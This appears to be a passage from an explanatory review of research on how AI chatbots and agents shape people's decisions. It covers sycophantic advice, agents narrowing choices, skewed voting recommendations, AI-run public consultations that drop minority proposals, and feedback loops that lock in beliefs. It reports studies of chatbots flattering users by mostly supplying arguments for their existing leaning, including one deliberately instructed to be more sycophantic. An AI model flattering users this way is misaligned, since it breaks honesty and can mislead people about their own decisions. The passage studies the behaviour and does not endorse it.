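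A sycophantic adviser supplies arguments for whatever the user already leans toward, so one might expect it to make people's decisions differ more. After the chat, people inclined to save would save even more, and those inclined to invest would invest more. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested this with 1,510 American adults and 30 decision tasks. They took almost the whole set of tasks from an earlier study, which kept them from picking the ones most likely to show an effect. In one task, people divide $1,000 between a savings account and a stock fund. In others, they decide how much of $3 to send to a stranger, work out a tax bill, or rate a policy that would raise incomes but also prices.

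Each participant faced ten of the tasks, and each task had four steps:

1. The participant read the task and answered two questions to show that they had understood it.
2. They said which way they were leaning, for example toward putting more money in savings or more in the fund.
3. A computer randomly gave them no chat, a chat with an ordinary chatbot, or a chat with a more sycophantic one. The last had an extra instruction to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons.
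4. They made their final decision.

Participants chatted with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 for two and a half to four minutes. They began by telling the chatbot which way they were leaning, using a ready-made message they could edit.

Because everyone stated a leaning before the random assignment, the researchers could measure how far apart the two sides ended up:

effect = (*U*₁ − *D*₁) − (*U*₀ − *D*₀)

Here *U* is the average choice of people who leaned toward the higher option and *D* is the average choice of those who leaned toward the lower one, with a chat (1) or without (0). Suppose that without a chat, people leaning toward the fund invest $700 and people leaning toward savings invest $300. With a chat, they invest $650 and $340. The gap shrinks from $400 to $310, so the effect is −$90. Dividing the effect by the standard deviation of choices made without a chat lets researchers combine results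 from tasks measured in different units.

The ordinary chatbot flattered people, giving 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Even so, the gap between the two sides shrank by 0.22 standard deviations, about a fifth of the 1.03 gap without a chat. The estimates pointed toward convergence in 25 of the 30 tasks. By a lenient statistical standard, ten tasks showed convergence and one, about how much to pay for coffee, showed divergence. Chance alone would produce about three such results in 30 tasks, so the coffee result is weak evidence of divergence.

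Conlon and Schwardmann also asked 249 researchers, mostly in economics, psychology and computer science, to predict the outcome. Most (82.3%) expected the advice to make people differ more, and only 10% expected as much convergence as the experiment found. Before making their predictions, the researchers had answered a question about whether the chatbot would be sycophantic, which may have made flattery seem more important than it was.

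The comparison with the experts used a smaller estimate of the convergence, 0.134 standard deviations. Three of the tasks had only two options, and almost everyone who leans toward "yes" goes on to choose it, so any wavering, even at random, can only narrow the gap. For these three tasks, the researchers replaced the choice with how certain people were that one option was better. The smaller figure is probably the safer estimate of how far people's judgements moved.

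Flattery did make a difference. The more sycophantic chatbot's arguments supported the user's leaning 77% of the time, compared with 62% for the ordinary one, and the convergence almost disappeared, at 0.03 standard deviations. But even this chatbot didn't leave people further apart than no chat would have.

### How flattering advice can still inform

Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that people discount the flattery and keep the information. Suppose a cook knows that a friend rates every meal two points too high. The cook reads an 8 as a 6 and learns as much as from an honest critic. If the friend starts adding three points without the cook knowing, the cook will overrate the food by one. On this account, flattery does no harm on average when users expect it, but misleads them when there is more of it than they expect. People who used AI at least weekly converged more than people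 who used it less, which fits this account if regular users know better what to expect.

Other results also suggest that people learned something. On tasks with a correct answer, people who had talked to the ordinary chatbot made errors 0.12 standard deviations smaller. The two sides moved closer together when the chatbot stated more facts and, on these tasks, when it mentioned a number near the correct answer. They did not converge more in longer chats, which counts against the idea that people merely benefited from extra time to think.

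These links are weaker evidence than the main result, because nobody randomly assigned how many facts a conversation contained. People who are open to changing their minds may ask for more facts. A direct test would randomly vary the number of facts and keep the level of flattery the same.

The result may apply to other chatbots. The researchers sent the same opening messages to 102 other models, and all of them gave more supporting than opposing arguments, with no upward trend in this imbalance since 2024. About three-quarters were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment. But the researchers didn't test how talking to these models affects people's decisions, so that effect is inferred from the models' first replies. Participants in the experiment found the more sycophantic version of its chatbot slightly less useful, so companies may gain little by adding flattery.

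The result is less certain to apply to politics, where the chatbot that Rathje and colleagues told to validate users did make attitudes more extreme. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that flattery may have a larger effect when an issue is part of someone's identity, which is rarely true of how much to put in a savings account.

### When convergence is learning and when it is loss

When a task has a correct answer, the investigator can check whether people's answers moved closer to it. Suppose a tax bill is $9,000 and two people first estimate $7,000 and $11,000. If their final estimates are $8,500 and $9,500, they have learned something, but if both end at $12,000, they have converged on a mistake. In this experiment, accuracy improved, which indicates that people were learning on average.

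Only seven of the 30 tasks count as objective, however. On the others, people who had chatted became more confident that they had made the best decision for themselves, but persuasion can raise confidence without improving the decision.

It is better to check whether the remaining differences between people's choices still fit their circumstances. Someone who will need their $1,000 for rent has good reason to keep it in savings, while someone with a year's salary in reserve can afford to risk it. If people with small reserves save more after the advice and people with large reserves invest more, the advice has helped them act on the reasons that matter, even if their choices are closer together overall. If everyone puts about 60% in the fund whatever their reserves, the chatbot has replaced their reasons with a rule of thumb. An investigator could distinguish these cases by recording people's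 circumstances beforehand and comparing how well those circumstances predict choices with and without the advice.

The gap between the two sides also doesn't measure other kinds of influence. Across all the tasks, the sides moved toward each other by nearly equal amounts, so the overall average barely changed. But the "higher" option means different things in different tasks, such as giving more to a stranger or investing more, so upward shifts in some tasks could have cancelled out downward shifts in others.

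The chats also changed what people thought was normal. After a chat with the ordinary bot, the two sides' guesses about what others had chosen were 0.11 standard deviations closer together. People apparently treated the bot's reply as a hint about what most people do. If a chatbot exaggerates how common a view is, it could discourage people who disagree from saying so, as the spiral of silence theory predicts.

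### Two kinds of variety in delegated choices

People can discount an adviser's flattery, but they may never see the options an agent passed over when it booked a hotel or picked a film for them. Matz and colleagues studied how this affects two kinds of variety. Distinctiveness is how far a person's choices differ from what is popular, and personal breadth is how varied those choices are. Someone who watches only obscure Westerns has high distinctiveness and low breadth, while someone who watches the biggest hit in every genre has the reverse.

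Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025), in *The Basic B**** Effect*, which they revised in 2026, measured distinctiveness by taking the median popularity of a person's choices and reversing the scale. For breadth across topics they used normalised entropy, which divides the Shannon entropy by its highest possible value:

*E* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ / ln *k*

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of choices in category *i*, and *k* is the number of categories. The result is 0 when all the choices fall in one category and 1 when they are spread evenly. Suppose someone picks ten films from a service with four genres.

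| Films in each genre | Entropy | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 1.28 | 0.92 |
| 8, 2, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.36 |

If an agent turns the first list into the second, it has narrowed this person's viewing considerably. Both calculations have to use the same number of categories, because a list of five comedies and five dramas scores 0.5 if the investigator counts all four genres, but the maximum of 1 if the investigator leaves out the two empty ones.

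### What the agents chose

The first of the two studies used data on 1,000 American Facebook users. For each user, the researchers made 50 pairs of pages that the person followed, such as those of singers, hobbies or brands, and asked GPT-4o to pick one page from each pair. It did this both as a generic agent, with no information about the user, and as a personalised agent, which was given the user's age and gender, ten other pages they followed, and a 20-line profile that a model had written from their status updates. The researchers compared each agent's picks with random picks from the same pairs. Since the user had chosen to follow both pages, any consistent difference from the random picks came from the agent.

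The second study recorded new choices by 348 people, who browsed catalogues of 150 films, 150 books and 150 podcasts and picked 10 to 15 items from each. Agents running on GPT-5 mini then chose the same number of items from the same catalogues. The personalised agent had a 20-line profile drawn from the person's ChatGPT history.

The table shows the difference between the agents' choices and the baseline in standard deviations. A negative number means the agents' choices were less distinctive or less varied than the baseline.

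| Measure | Generic agent | Personalised agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Facebook pages** | | |
| Distinctiveness | −0.21 | −0.08 |
| Breadth across topics | −0.21 | −0.31 |
| Breadth in followers' personalities | +0.12 | −0.09 |
| **Films, books and podcasts** | | |
| Distinctiveness | −2.20 | +0.74 |
| Breadth across genres | +0.29 | −0.02 (no clear difference) |
| Breadth in item descriptions | +0.29 | −0.18 |

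The generic agent chose more popular items in both studies. Its effect was about ten times as large in the second, perhaps because it could choose from a whole catalogue. In the first study, on Facebook, it could only choose between two pages the person already liked. The personalised agent preserved distinctiveness better, and in the second study its picks were less popular than the ones people made for themselves. But it gave people a narrower range than the generic agent did on every measure of breadth.

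The first study's human data are old, from people who followed those pages between 2007 and 2012. The researchers also dropped about 8,000 of the 50,000 pairs because an agent, usually the generic one, failed to name one of the two pages. The second study avoids both problems. All the agents in both studies ran on OpenAI's models, so other companies' agents might behave differently.

Matz and colleagues measured distinctiveness by each item's popularity in the outside world and didn't compare people's lists with each other. Their measure therefore cannot establish their conclusion that personalisation helped people to stay distinct from one another. If a personalised agent recommended the same little-known documentary to all 348 people, each person's distinctiveness score would rise even though their viewing had become more alike. An investigator should also count how many items two randomly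 chosen users have in common, with and without the agent.

Average scores can also hide a poor match to individuals. If an agent gives an adventurous reader a cautious list and a cautious reader an adventurous one, the average stays the same but neither list suits its reader. People whose own choices were especially varied or unusual mostly didn't get more varied or unusual lists from their personalised agents. The main exception was an agent that knew what the person had already picked from the same catalogue, especially when it chose all its items at once.

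Neither study tested how much people would have enjoyed the agents' choices. Someone who wants only true-crime podcasts loses nothing from a narrow list, and a film may be popular because it is good.

### Choosing one item at a time

In the second study, the researchers also varied how the agents worked. Some chose all their items at once, and others chose them one at a time. Personalised agents had the profile from the person's ChatGPT history, the list of items the person had picked in that catalogue, or both. Agents with the list could not pick items on it.

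| What the agent knew | Distinctiveness, all at once | Distinctiveness, one at a time | Breadth across genres, all at once | Breadth across genres, one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −2.20 | −2.44 | +0.29 | −0.80 |
| Profile | +0.74 | +0.57 | −0.02 | −0.16 |
| Earlier picks | −0.20 | +0.49 | −0.04 | −1.58 |
| Both | +0.69 | +0.71 | −0.02 | −0.83 |

Choosing one item at a time reduced breadth for every kind of agent. The largest loss, 1.58 standard deviations, came when the agent knew the person's earlier picks. For the agent that knew only earlier picks, choosing this way raised distinctiveness from slightly below the person's own level to well above it. That is an exception to Matz and colleagues' statement that choosing one item at a time made the loss of distinctiveness worse.

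The set-up may explain why breadth suffered. When an agent was given the person's earlier picks, the researchers added each new item it chose to that list before its next choice. If someone has chosen five thrillers and three comedies, the agent may add a thriller. The list then has six thrillers, which gives the agent even more reason to add another. The generic agent had no record of its earlier choices, so it couldn't balance one genre against another. An agent that picks all its items together can check whether it has ten thrillers and replace a few.

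People rarely ask for twelve films at once. An agent that picks something to watch every Friday chooses one item at a time, so a test that asks it for a single long list could miss most of the narrowing. The investigator should run the agent as people will use it, over as many choices as they are likely to delegate.

One result suggests that leaving the final choice to people preserves more of the variety in their choices. Some participants browsed the catalogue in random order, some in an order ranked by a model for a general audience, and some in an order the model tailored to them. The order made almost no difference to how distinctive or varied their choices were. However, participants could still see all 150 items, while a chatbot that suggests three films shows only those three. Matz and colleagues did not test such a chatbot, but they propose letting users set how widely an agent explores.

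### Voting advice

Voting advice is easier to check than film advice because established voting aid websites already match people with parties. Users say whether they agree with a list of policy statements, and the site compares their answers with the parties' positions using a published method. Before the parliamentary election of 29 October 2025, the Dutch data protection authority compared chatbots with two of these sites, Kieskompas and StemWijzer.

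Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026) describes the method. The authority used the sites' statements to build profiles of imaginary voters, each in line with the views of a particular party. It then asked each chatbot for the three parties that best suited each profile and checked whether the advice matched the party on which the profile was based. The authority used 1,500 profiles and tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Mistral and Grok, according to Al Jazeera's *Don’t ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025).

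Either the far-right PVV or GroenLinks-PvdA, an alliance of greens and social democrats, came first in more than 56% of cases, and in over 80% for one chatbot. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025), the press release that announced the results, adds that four parties (BBB, CDA, SGP and DENK) almost never came first, even for profiles that exactly matched their views. Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) puts the PVV's share at 30% and GroenLinks-PvdA's at 25%.

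The 56% figure needs a baseline, since a perfect adviser would also name these two parties for the voters who agree with them. If ten parties had the same number of profiles each, a perfect adviser would put these two first in 20% of cases, so a chatbot that did so in 56% would be wrong in at least 36% of cases. The true error rate depends on how many profiles the authority built for each party.

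The authority calls the pattern a vacuum-cleaner effect. The chatbots assigned most left-wing, progressive profiles to GroenLinks-PvdA and most right-wing, conservative ones to the PVV, and they hardly ever recommended parties in the centre. Such advice can cause convergence and polarisation at once. For example, ten voters, five on the left and five on the right, might each match a different party. If a chatbot sends all five on the left to one party and all five on the right to another, the number of parties falls from ten to two, while the two sides may end up further apart. To detect both effects, an investigator has to count the parties and measure the gap between the sides. Conlon and Schwardmann looked only at the gap, which would show the divergence in this example but not the loss of variety.

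The test is also limited because real voters rarely agree with one party on everything, and because the authority did not study whether anyone followed the advice.

A later German study used real voters. Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, took 6,022 people who had voted in the 2025 federal election and had told a survey their views on taxes, immigration and climate policy, along with how important each issue was to them. Google's Gemini 3 Flash received only these answers and had to recommend a party. The researchers scored how well each party *j* fitted a voter with the formula

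fit = −Σ *w*ᵢ |*x*ᵢ − *z*ᵢⱼ|

where *x*ᵢ is the voter's position on issue *i* from 1 to 11, *z*ᵢⱼ is the party's position according to political scientists, and *w*ᵢ is the importance of the issue from 1 to 5. A perfect fit scores zero.

In an invented example, a voter is at 8 on taxes, 4 on immigration and 3 on climate, with importance ratings of 2, 5 and 4. Party A is at 7, 6 and 4, so its fit is −(2 × 1 + 5 × 2 + 4 × 1), or −16. Party B is at 4, 5 and 3, so its fit is −(2 × 4 + 5 × 1 + 4 × 0), or −13. Party B fits better because it is closer on immigration and climate, the two issues this voter cares about most. Without the importance ratings, party A would fit better.

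Gemini recommended the best-fitting party to just under 70% of the voters. For a slim majority, the party it recommended fitted better than the one they had voted for, and for just over 10% it fitted worse. People with little interest in politics or less formal education stood to gain the most. People vote on more than the three issues in this formula, so a better fit doesn't prove that someone voted for the wrong party.

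But the errors favoured some parties over others. Gemini recommended the far-right AfD about one and a half times as often as the formula did, and hardly ever recommended two smaller parties, Die Linke and the BSW. The choice of issues can't explain this, because Gemini and the formula used the same three. A Danish analysis described in the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) also found that popular chatbots tend to favour certain parties.

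The German and Dutch tests used different models, parties and kinds of voter, so although the German results look better, they don't show that chatbots have improved. An overall success rate also isn't enough, as the German results show. If 5% of voters fit a small party best and a chatbot never recommends it, the chatbot can still be right for up to 95% of voters. An auditor should therefore report, for each party, how many of the voters who fit it best are told to vote for it. The same test would work for the bus consultation. The city could write profiles of residents who would benefit from riding on school buses, ask the assistant what each should propose, and count how often it suggests that idea.

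## Using AI to collect and summarise what a group wants

In a public consultation, a city asks residents a question, follows up on unclear replies, groups the replies by idea, summarises them, and sometimes drafts a statement that most residents can accept. AI can now do any of these steps. A rare proposal can be lost at each one, so modest losses add up. If each of five steps keeps 80% of the rare proposals, only about a third reach the end.

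At least seven US federal agencies report using AI tools to help analyse public comments on proposed rules, according to *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026), which presents a collection of 42.3 million such comments. How agencies analyse comments matters because the comments can shape the final rules. Among comments the researchers linked to a provision the agency had changed, about 11% had wording that went directly into the final rule. For newly added provisions, the figure was 26%.

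Some views are missing before AI plays any part, because a summary can't include proposals that nobody sent. *Lost in Translation* (2025) reports that when three governments asked the public about AI policy, Australia received 510 comments, the United States 326 and Colombia 73. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, argue for AI-assisted deliberation partly because methods without AI also have limits. Citizens' assemblies usually hold only 50 to 200 people, and officials struggle to extract anything useful from huge numbers of repetitive comments. It may therefore be fairest to compare an AI summary with what a tired official would learn from skimming the same comments.

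### Asking through an AI interviewer

A standard survey offers the answers its designers thought of. If a city's form lists more frequent buses, lower fares and new routes, a resident who wants to ride on idle school buses has no box to tick. An AI interviewer lets people answer in their own words and asks follow-up questions.

In *AI Conversational Interviewing*, Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026) tried this with 571 people in Germany, who discussed migration with an AI by voice or chat and then took a standard survey on the same subject. A large majority said that the conversation captured their views much better than the survey did, and the transcripts support that judgement. Supporters of the Social Democrats and of the liberal FDP had fairly close average scores on an 11-point scale of attitudes to immigration (5.2 and 6.6), but social cohesion took up 19% of what the Social Democrats'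 supporters said in the conversations and only 9% of what the FDP's supporters said.

Even so, many participants would rather take the standard survey next time, especially those who had typed their answers. Typing is tiring, and replies in the chat grew shorter after about the tenth exchange. Most people who had chosen to speak rather than type preferred the conversation.

These ratings come only from people who finished. The researchers assigned 1,039 people to the interviews. They lost about a quarter because they couldn't match interview records to survey records, and others dropped out, particularly people who had to use voice. If people with little patience for typing or talking to a machine give up, an interview can miss their views and still get good ratings from everyone else.

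Comparisons with human interviewers are scarce. In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned students to text interviews with either a small AI model or a trained but non-expert person, and analysed 41 of the interviews. The AI asked more than twice as many questions, and the students it interviewed wrote about 65% more text. The researchers detected no difference in how specific the answers were, but the sample was too small to rule out a gap of up to three quarters of a point on a five-point scale. Only students interviewed by the AI skipped questions.

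### What people will tell a machine

An AI interviewer could also bring out views that people hide from one another. The economist Xavier Jaravel, who helped run AI interviews with French voters and others, told Fast Company Middle East that half the respondents would prefer an AI for a repeat interview, about 15% would prefer a person, and about 35% didn't mind. Many felt that the AI wouldn't judge them. *Chatbots for Data Collection in Surveys* (2025) found weaker preferences. Fourteen people found it easier to disclose things to a chatbot, six preferred a person, and 44 saw little difference.

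*MimiTalk* (2025) compared actual interviews, which are stronger evidence than what people say they would disclose. It found people franker with an AI about sensitive matters such as academic integrity and unethical uses of AI. *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026) found that some participants felt freer to share without a human listener, but others gave shallower answers because there was nobody to engage with.

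Like an AI interviewer, an anonymous web form has no human listener. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (Tirumala, Jain and colleagues, 2025), a review written partly by staff of a company in the field, cites years of research suggesting that people are more forthcoming about sensitive topics in automated surveys than with human interviewers. Any gain in candour from an AI interviewer may therefore come from removing the person, and a city that already uses anonymous forms may see little of it. To test this, the city could randomly assign residents to a form, an AI interviewer or a human interviewer, and count the nonconforming views in each group.

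Voice interviews can also lose views when the software mishears people. According to the same review, the best speech recognition gets about 5% of English words wrong, but real-time transcription averages about 11%, and heavy accents can raise the error rate. The software can check an answer picked from a list against that list, but it can't check an unexpected proposal this way.

### Follow-up questions that change the answer

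Follow-up questions encourage people to explain their views, and explaining a view can change it. In *An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys*, Austin, Hohe and colleagues (2025) asked 2,243 American adults about immigration and tariffs. Some answered a multiple-choice question and then discussed it with an AI that could ask up to three follow-up questions. Others took the survey without AI. On average, people who talked with the AI gave 0.75 more reasons on immigration and 0.63 more on tariffs than those who didn't, according to *AI Interviews Deepen Survey Responses But May Also Shape Opinions* (IDEA at The Ohio State University, 2025).

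When people answered the same multiple-choice question again later, those who had explained their first answer to the AI had moved slightly further from the middle of the scale. The AI had been told not to ask leading questions, so it had no side to argue for. But it asked people for their reasons, and someone who has just stated a position may mainly remember reasons that support it. Slovic's work suggests that neither the quick answer nor the considered one is simply the true one, so a city that uses AI follow-ups should ask its main question before and after them and keep both answers.

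Other follow-up questions check the software's interpretation, and these are riskier for rare ideas. In *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing*, Barari, Angbazo and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,800 Americans. For some participants, a chatbot sorted each answer into a category and asked whether it had understood correctly. People confirmed 92% to 96% of the proposed categories, depending on the question, but human coders who read a sample of the answers agreed with only 61% to 91%. The largest discrepancy was over "none of the above", which coders applied to 10% to 40% of answers and respondents chose less than 5% of the time.

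Barari and colleagues attribute this to acquiescence, the habit of saying yes to survey questions. Suppose a resident proposes opening the school buses, and the chatbot asks whether she wants more frequent services. She more or less does, so she says yes, and the record now contains a common request that she has confirmed.

Another explanation is that respondents know what they meant, while coders have to guess. An investigator could test between the two explanations by deliberately offering a wrong category to a few randomly chosen participants. If many accept it, participants' confirmations are weak evidence that the categories are right. The survey used a descendant of GPT-3 in July 2024. Current models probably choose better categories, but people could still agree out of politeness.

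### Grouping and selecting the replies

The ideas a city can count depend on the categories used to sort the replies. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed 1,500 people's descriptions of how AI should behave, letting a language model build its own list of categories as it read. The categories were useful and coherent at first, but became too broad or redundant as the model read more, and it rarely corrected them. In a city with thousands of replies, "use idle school buses" could become "better use of vehicles" and then "improve services".

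The researchers switched to categories chosen by people, but even a sound category can hide disagreement. Truthfulness was the most popular request, at 49%, but some people wanted sourced claims, some wanted expert opinion and some wanted unpopular views. Reporting only that half of people want truthful AI would leave out that last group completely. Human coders also disagreed about which categories applied. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, two human coders scored 0.49, and a person and the model scored 0.55 on the same sample.

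Merging duplicates can also remove new ideas. One US consultation in 2017 drew about 25 million comments, many of them copies of campaign letters. It is sensible to group near-identical texts and analyse one from each group, as Spangher and colleagues did, but if a resident adds an original sentence to a campaign letter and the software selects a different copy, the analysis will leave that sentence out.

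Some systems summarise only a selection of the comments people have made. *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) describes VoicesView, a tool that answers questions about what people have said at city council meetings by retrieving ten comments and summarising them. If 20 of 1,000 comments proposed using school buses, ten comments picked at random would have about an 82% chance of including none of them. VoicesView searches for comments instead of picking them at random, so someone who asks about school buses will probably find the proposal. But someone who asks how to improve the buses may get ten typical complaints, so the tool works best for people who already know which idea they are looking for.

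### How well summaries cover minority opinions

The most direct evidence on summaries comes from *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (Zhu et al., 2025). The researchers collected 1,000 opinions from Americans on tariffs and another 1,000 on how AI changes life, and had several language models summarise each set. A separate model, trained on people's ratings of such summaries, scored how well the summaries represented each opinion, from 0 to 1.

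They defined minority opinions in two ways. The first was to ask participants whether their opinion differed from most people's. Every model represented those who said yes less well than everyone else, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. The second was to use software to group opinions by stance or topic and pick out those whose embeddings lay far from their neighbours. Most models represented these less well too, by an average of 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. For opinions chosen at random, the gap was only 0.001 to 0.002, so the smaller size of the minority groups can't explain the result.

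The two definitions picked out largely different people, with an overlap below 10%. One participant used AI to help brew kombucha, which is rare, but didn't feel unusual. Another felt unusual for being unsure whether tariffs would help or harm, though that uncertainty is common. An auditor who only asks people whether they feel outnumbered will miss many new ideas, because the people who have them often don't know they are new.

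An average gap of 0.04 could mean that the summary covers every unusual opinion slightly less well, or that it covers nine out of ten normally but scores 0.4 lower on the tenth. The scoring model is also imperfect. Its scores correlated at about 0.48 with people's ratings, well above the 0.20 or so of the next best model, but it may score unusual opinions too low simply because they are harder to match to a summary. The control with random opinions wouldn't reveal that error, but researchers could find it by asking the people who wrote the unusual opinions to look for them in the summary. Any short summary favours common views, so a fair test also needs a summary of the same length written by a person for comparison.

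Findings differ on whether the order of the comments affects the summary. Zhu and colleagues found no meaningful effect. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) reports that moving a left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning article to the front of the input usually changed a word-overlap score by less than 0.02. But *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) cites earlier work in which summaries of tweets sorted by dialect favoured whichever group came first. These results can all be right, because an average score may barely change when a summary leaves out a single proposal.

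Researchers can check a summary for particular omissions. *Explanation Systems for Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting* (2026) uses a method from the theory of elections. It treats each comment as a voter who approves of the parts of the summary that resemble it, and calculates which voters have less than their share of representation. In one test, this method picked out comments about improving traffic flow, which hardly appeared in the summary.

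### Drafting a statement that people can share

A common statement is meant to leave things out, since it has to win broad support. The best-known system for writing one is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers described in 2024 and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Some of its developers review it in Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*. It works like an election:

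1. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One language model drafts a number of candidate statements, for example 32.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the candidates, based on that member's opinion.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and selects a winner.
5. Members criticise the winner, and the system repeats the process to produce a revised statement.

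In the experiments, participants endorsed the system's statements more than those of human mediators, and groups became less divided. The first statements gave majority and minority opinions weight in proportion to their numbers. After the critiques, the revised statements gave minority opinions more weight than that. AI drafting therefore doesn't have to favour the majority. Critiques may raise the minority's weight because people who disagree with a draft have more to say about it, although that explanation needs its own test.

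The voting rule, which the city can choose, also affects which ideas survive. In an invented example, five residents consider two statements. Statement A asks for more frequent buses, and Statement B asks for the same plus a trial of the school-bus proposal. Four residents would rate A at 8 and the fifth would rate it at 1, while all five would rate B at 7.

| Rule | Score for A | Score for B | Winner |
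|---|---|---|---|
| Number who prefer it | 4 | 1 | A |
| Average rating | 6.6 | 7 | B |
| Lowest rating | 1 | 7 | B |

The Habermas Machine used rankings, which would choose A here. Its developers explored choosing statements by average or lowest rating in an earlier system, but warn that ratings let people gain influence by exaggerating how strongly they feel. No rule can preserve the rare proposal if the first model never drafts a statement containing it, so an auditor should look for it in the losing statements as well as the winner. The experiments involved small groups, and a proposal from one member in five is much easier to keep than one from two residents in a hundred.

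### Replacing people with simulated ones

Instead of consulting residents, a city could ask language models to play them. Spangher and colleagues tested something close to this by having models comment on proposed US regulations. Only 18% to 30% of the models' feedback matched points that real commenters had made. The feedback was general and lacked the citations and personal experience that people supplied. Most models agreed more with government bodies than with any other group, sharing up to 68% of their claims, and least with labour unions, sharing as little as 26%. Giving the models personas didn't remove this skew.

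Simulated discussions can also overstate how much a group would agree. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, used records of 100 human groups that had discussed a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. Shao matched each group with a group of AI agents, and each agent started with one real participant's first answer. Of the 45 human groups in which everyone had spoken, 51% ended in full agreement. Starting from the same answers, 85% of the AI groups did so in an ordinary chat mode and 96% in a reasoning mode.

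When Shao replaced the puzzle's familiar letters and numbers with neutral words, 99% of the groups of agents in reasoning mode reached full agreement, but 74% of all groups agreed on a wrong answer. A forecast based on such groups would have greatly underestimated how many residents would still dissent after a discussion.

Unlike a logic puzzle, a bus consultation has no correct answer. Shao also reports that agents converged too little on a subjective task, so the error may not always go in the same direction. That makes simulated residents harder to use, since nobody can correct their results without data from real residents.

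### Planting proposals to see which survive

Before a consultation opens, the city can test how many unusual proposals its process loses. It invents 20 proposals that hardly anyone would otherwise make and has 20 testers each raise one in the AI interview, some confidently and some hesitantly. Wuttke and colleagues ran a similar rehearsal, in which assistants posed as difficult respondents. The city mixes the 20 records with 980 ordinary ones, perhaps from an earlier consultation, and runs all 1,000 through the later steps. It then shuffles the records and runs those steps again. After each step, a person with a list of the planted proposals checks which ones remain.

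The numbers in this table are invented.

| Where the proposal can still be found | First order | Shuffled | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers' instructions | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Interview records | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Categories | 11 | 12 | 9 |
| Summary | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Common statement | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the first order, grouping and summarising each lose seven proposals, while the interview loses two, so finer categories or a longer summary would help more than better follow-up questions. The losses in the last row matter least, because a common statement can't include 20 unusual ideas, though a summary can list them.

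The last column shows that only two planted proposals appear in both summaries, although the totals are similar, at four and five. If the proposals in each summary were picked at random from the 18 in the interview records, about one would appear in both. Which proposals get included may therefore depend largely on chance. Shuffling isn't necessarily the cause of the differences, because a model can produce a different summary from the same input. The city should also summarise the records twice in the first order, and attribute the differences to order only if shuffling changes which proposals are included more than a plain repeat does.

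Twenty proposals are enough to reveal a serious problem but not to compare two similar systems. If four of the 20 appear in the summary, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 44%. Repeating the test with new proposals would narrow that range. The city could also plant the same proposal in one record, then five, then 50, to learn how many residents have to suggest something before it appears in the summary. Having a member of staff summarise the same records within the same word limit would show how many of the losses come from the AI and how many from the limit.

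## Tracing effects that build up over repeated use and retraining

The effect of one conversation often fades within minutes or weeks, but someone who uses an assistant every day is exposed to its influence repeatedly. What that person writes may also help train the next version, creating a loop in which a model learns from people, influences what they say, and learns from them again.

Suppose 60% of residents want more frequent buses and 40% want lower fares. Preference learning enlarges majorities, so assume it squares the ratio between the two answers. The assistant then suggests more frequent buses 69% of the time. If half of the replies in the next version's training data copy the assistant and half are residents' own, about 65% of all the replies ask for more frequent buses. The new version then suggests them 77% of the time. After many more versions, the figure settles at 90%, although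 the residents' own preferences never changed. If every reply copied the assistant, the figure would approach 100%.

*LLM Biases* (2026) proves a similar result for choices that AI makes on users' behalf. When a model retrains on a mixture of those choices and people's own, its output becomes more concentrated over repeated rounds. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) lets users' preferences change as well and finds that the long-run outcome depends on whether reference data stays in the training set.

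A loop can also run without retraining. A journalist might ask a chatbot for the best films ever made and write an article based on its list, which the chatbot later finds through web search. *RAG Collapse* (2026) points out that software that detects AI-written text would miss this article because a person wrote it. Journalists who all rely on Google's top results create a similar loop, but AI makes derivative articles much cheaper to produce. *Technohybridism* (Liapis and Panagopoulos, 2026) describes a wider version, in which people and institutions keep reusing a machine's phrasing whether or not a developer trains on it.

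### How circulating confidence can lock in a belief

Lock-in occurs when a belief or value has become dominant and is very hard to dislodge, even with good evidence. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a mathematical model of how a feedback loop could produce it. In the model, a group of users and one AI try to estimate an unknown number, such as how many passengers a new bus route would carry. Each belief has a precision, defined as 1 divided by its variance, which measures how confident the holder is.

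1. In each round, every user makes a new measurement with some random error. The precision of their private evidence grows by the same amount each time.
2. The AI combines all the users' current beliefs. It multiplies the precision of each by *λ*₁, its trust in a user.
3. Each user combines their private evidence with the AI's belief, after multiplying the AI's precision by *λ*₂, their trust in the AI.
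4. The AI reads the users' updated beliefs, which now include its own earlier report, and the process repeats.

A trust of 1 means accepting the other side's confidence in full, and a trust of 0.1 means treating its report as a tenth as precise. Users double count evidence when they treat the AI's report as independent, because it partly repeats what they told it. The AI makes the same mistake with what users report.

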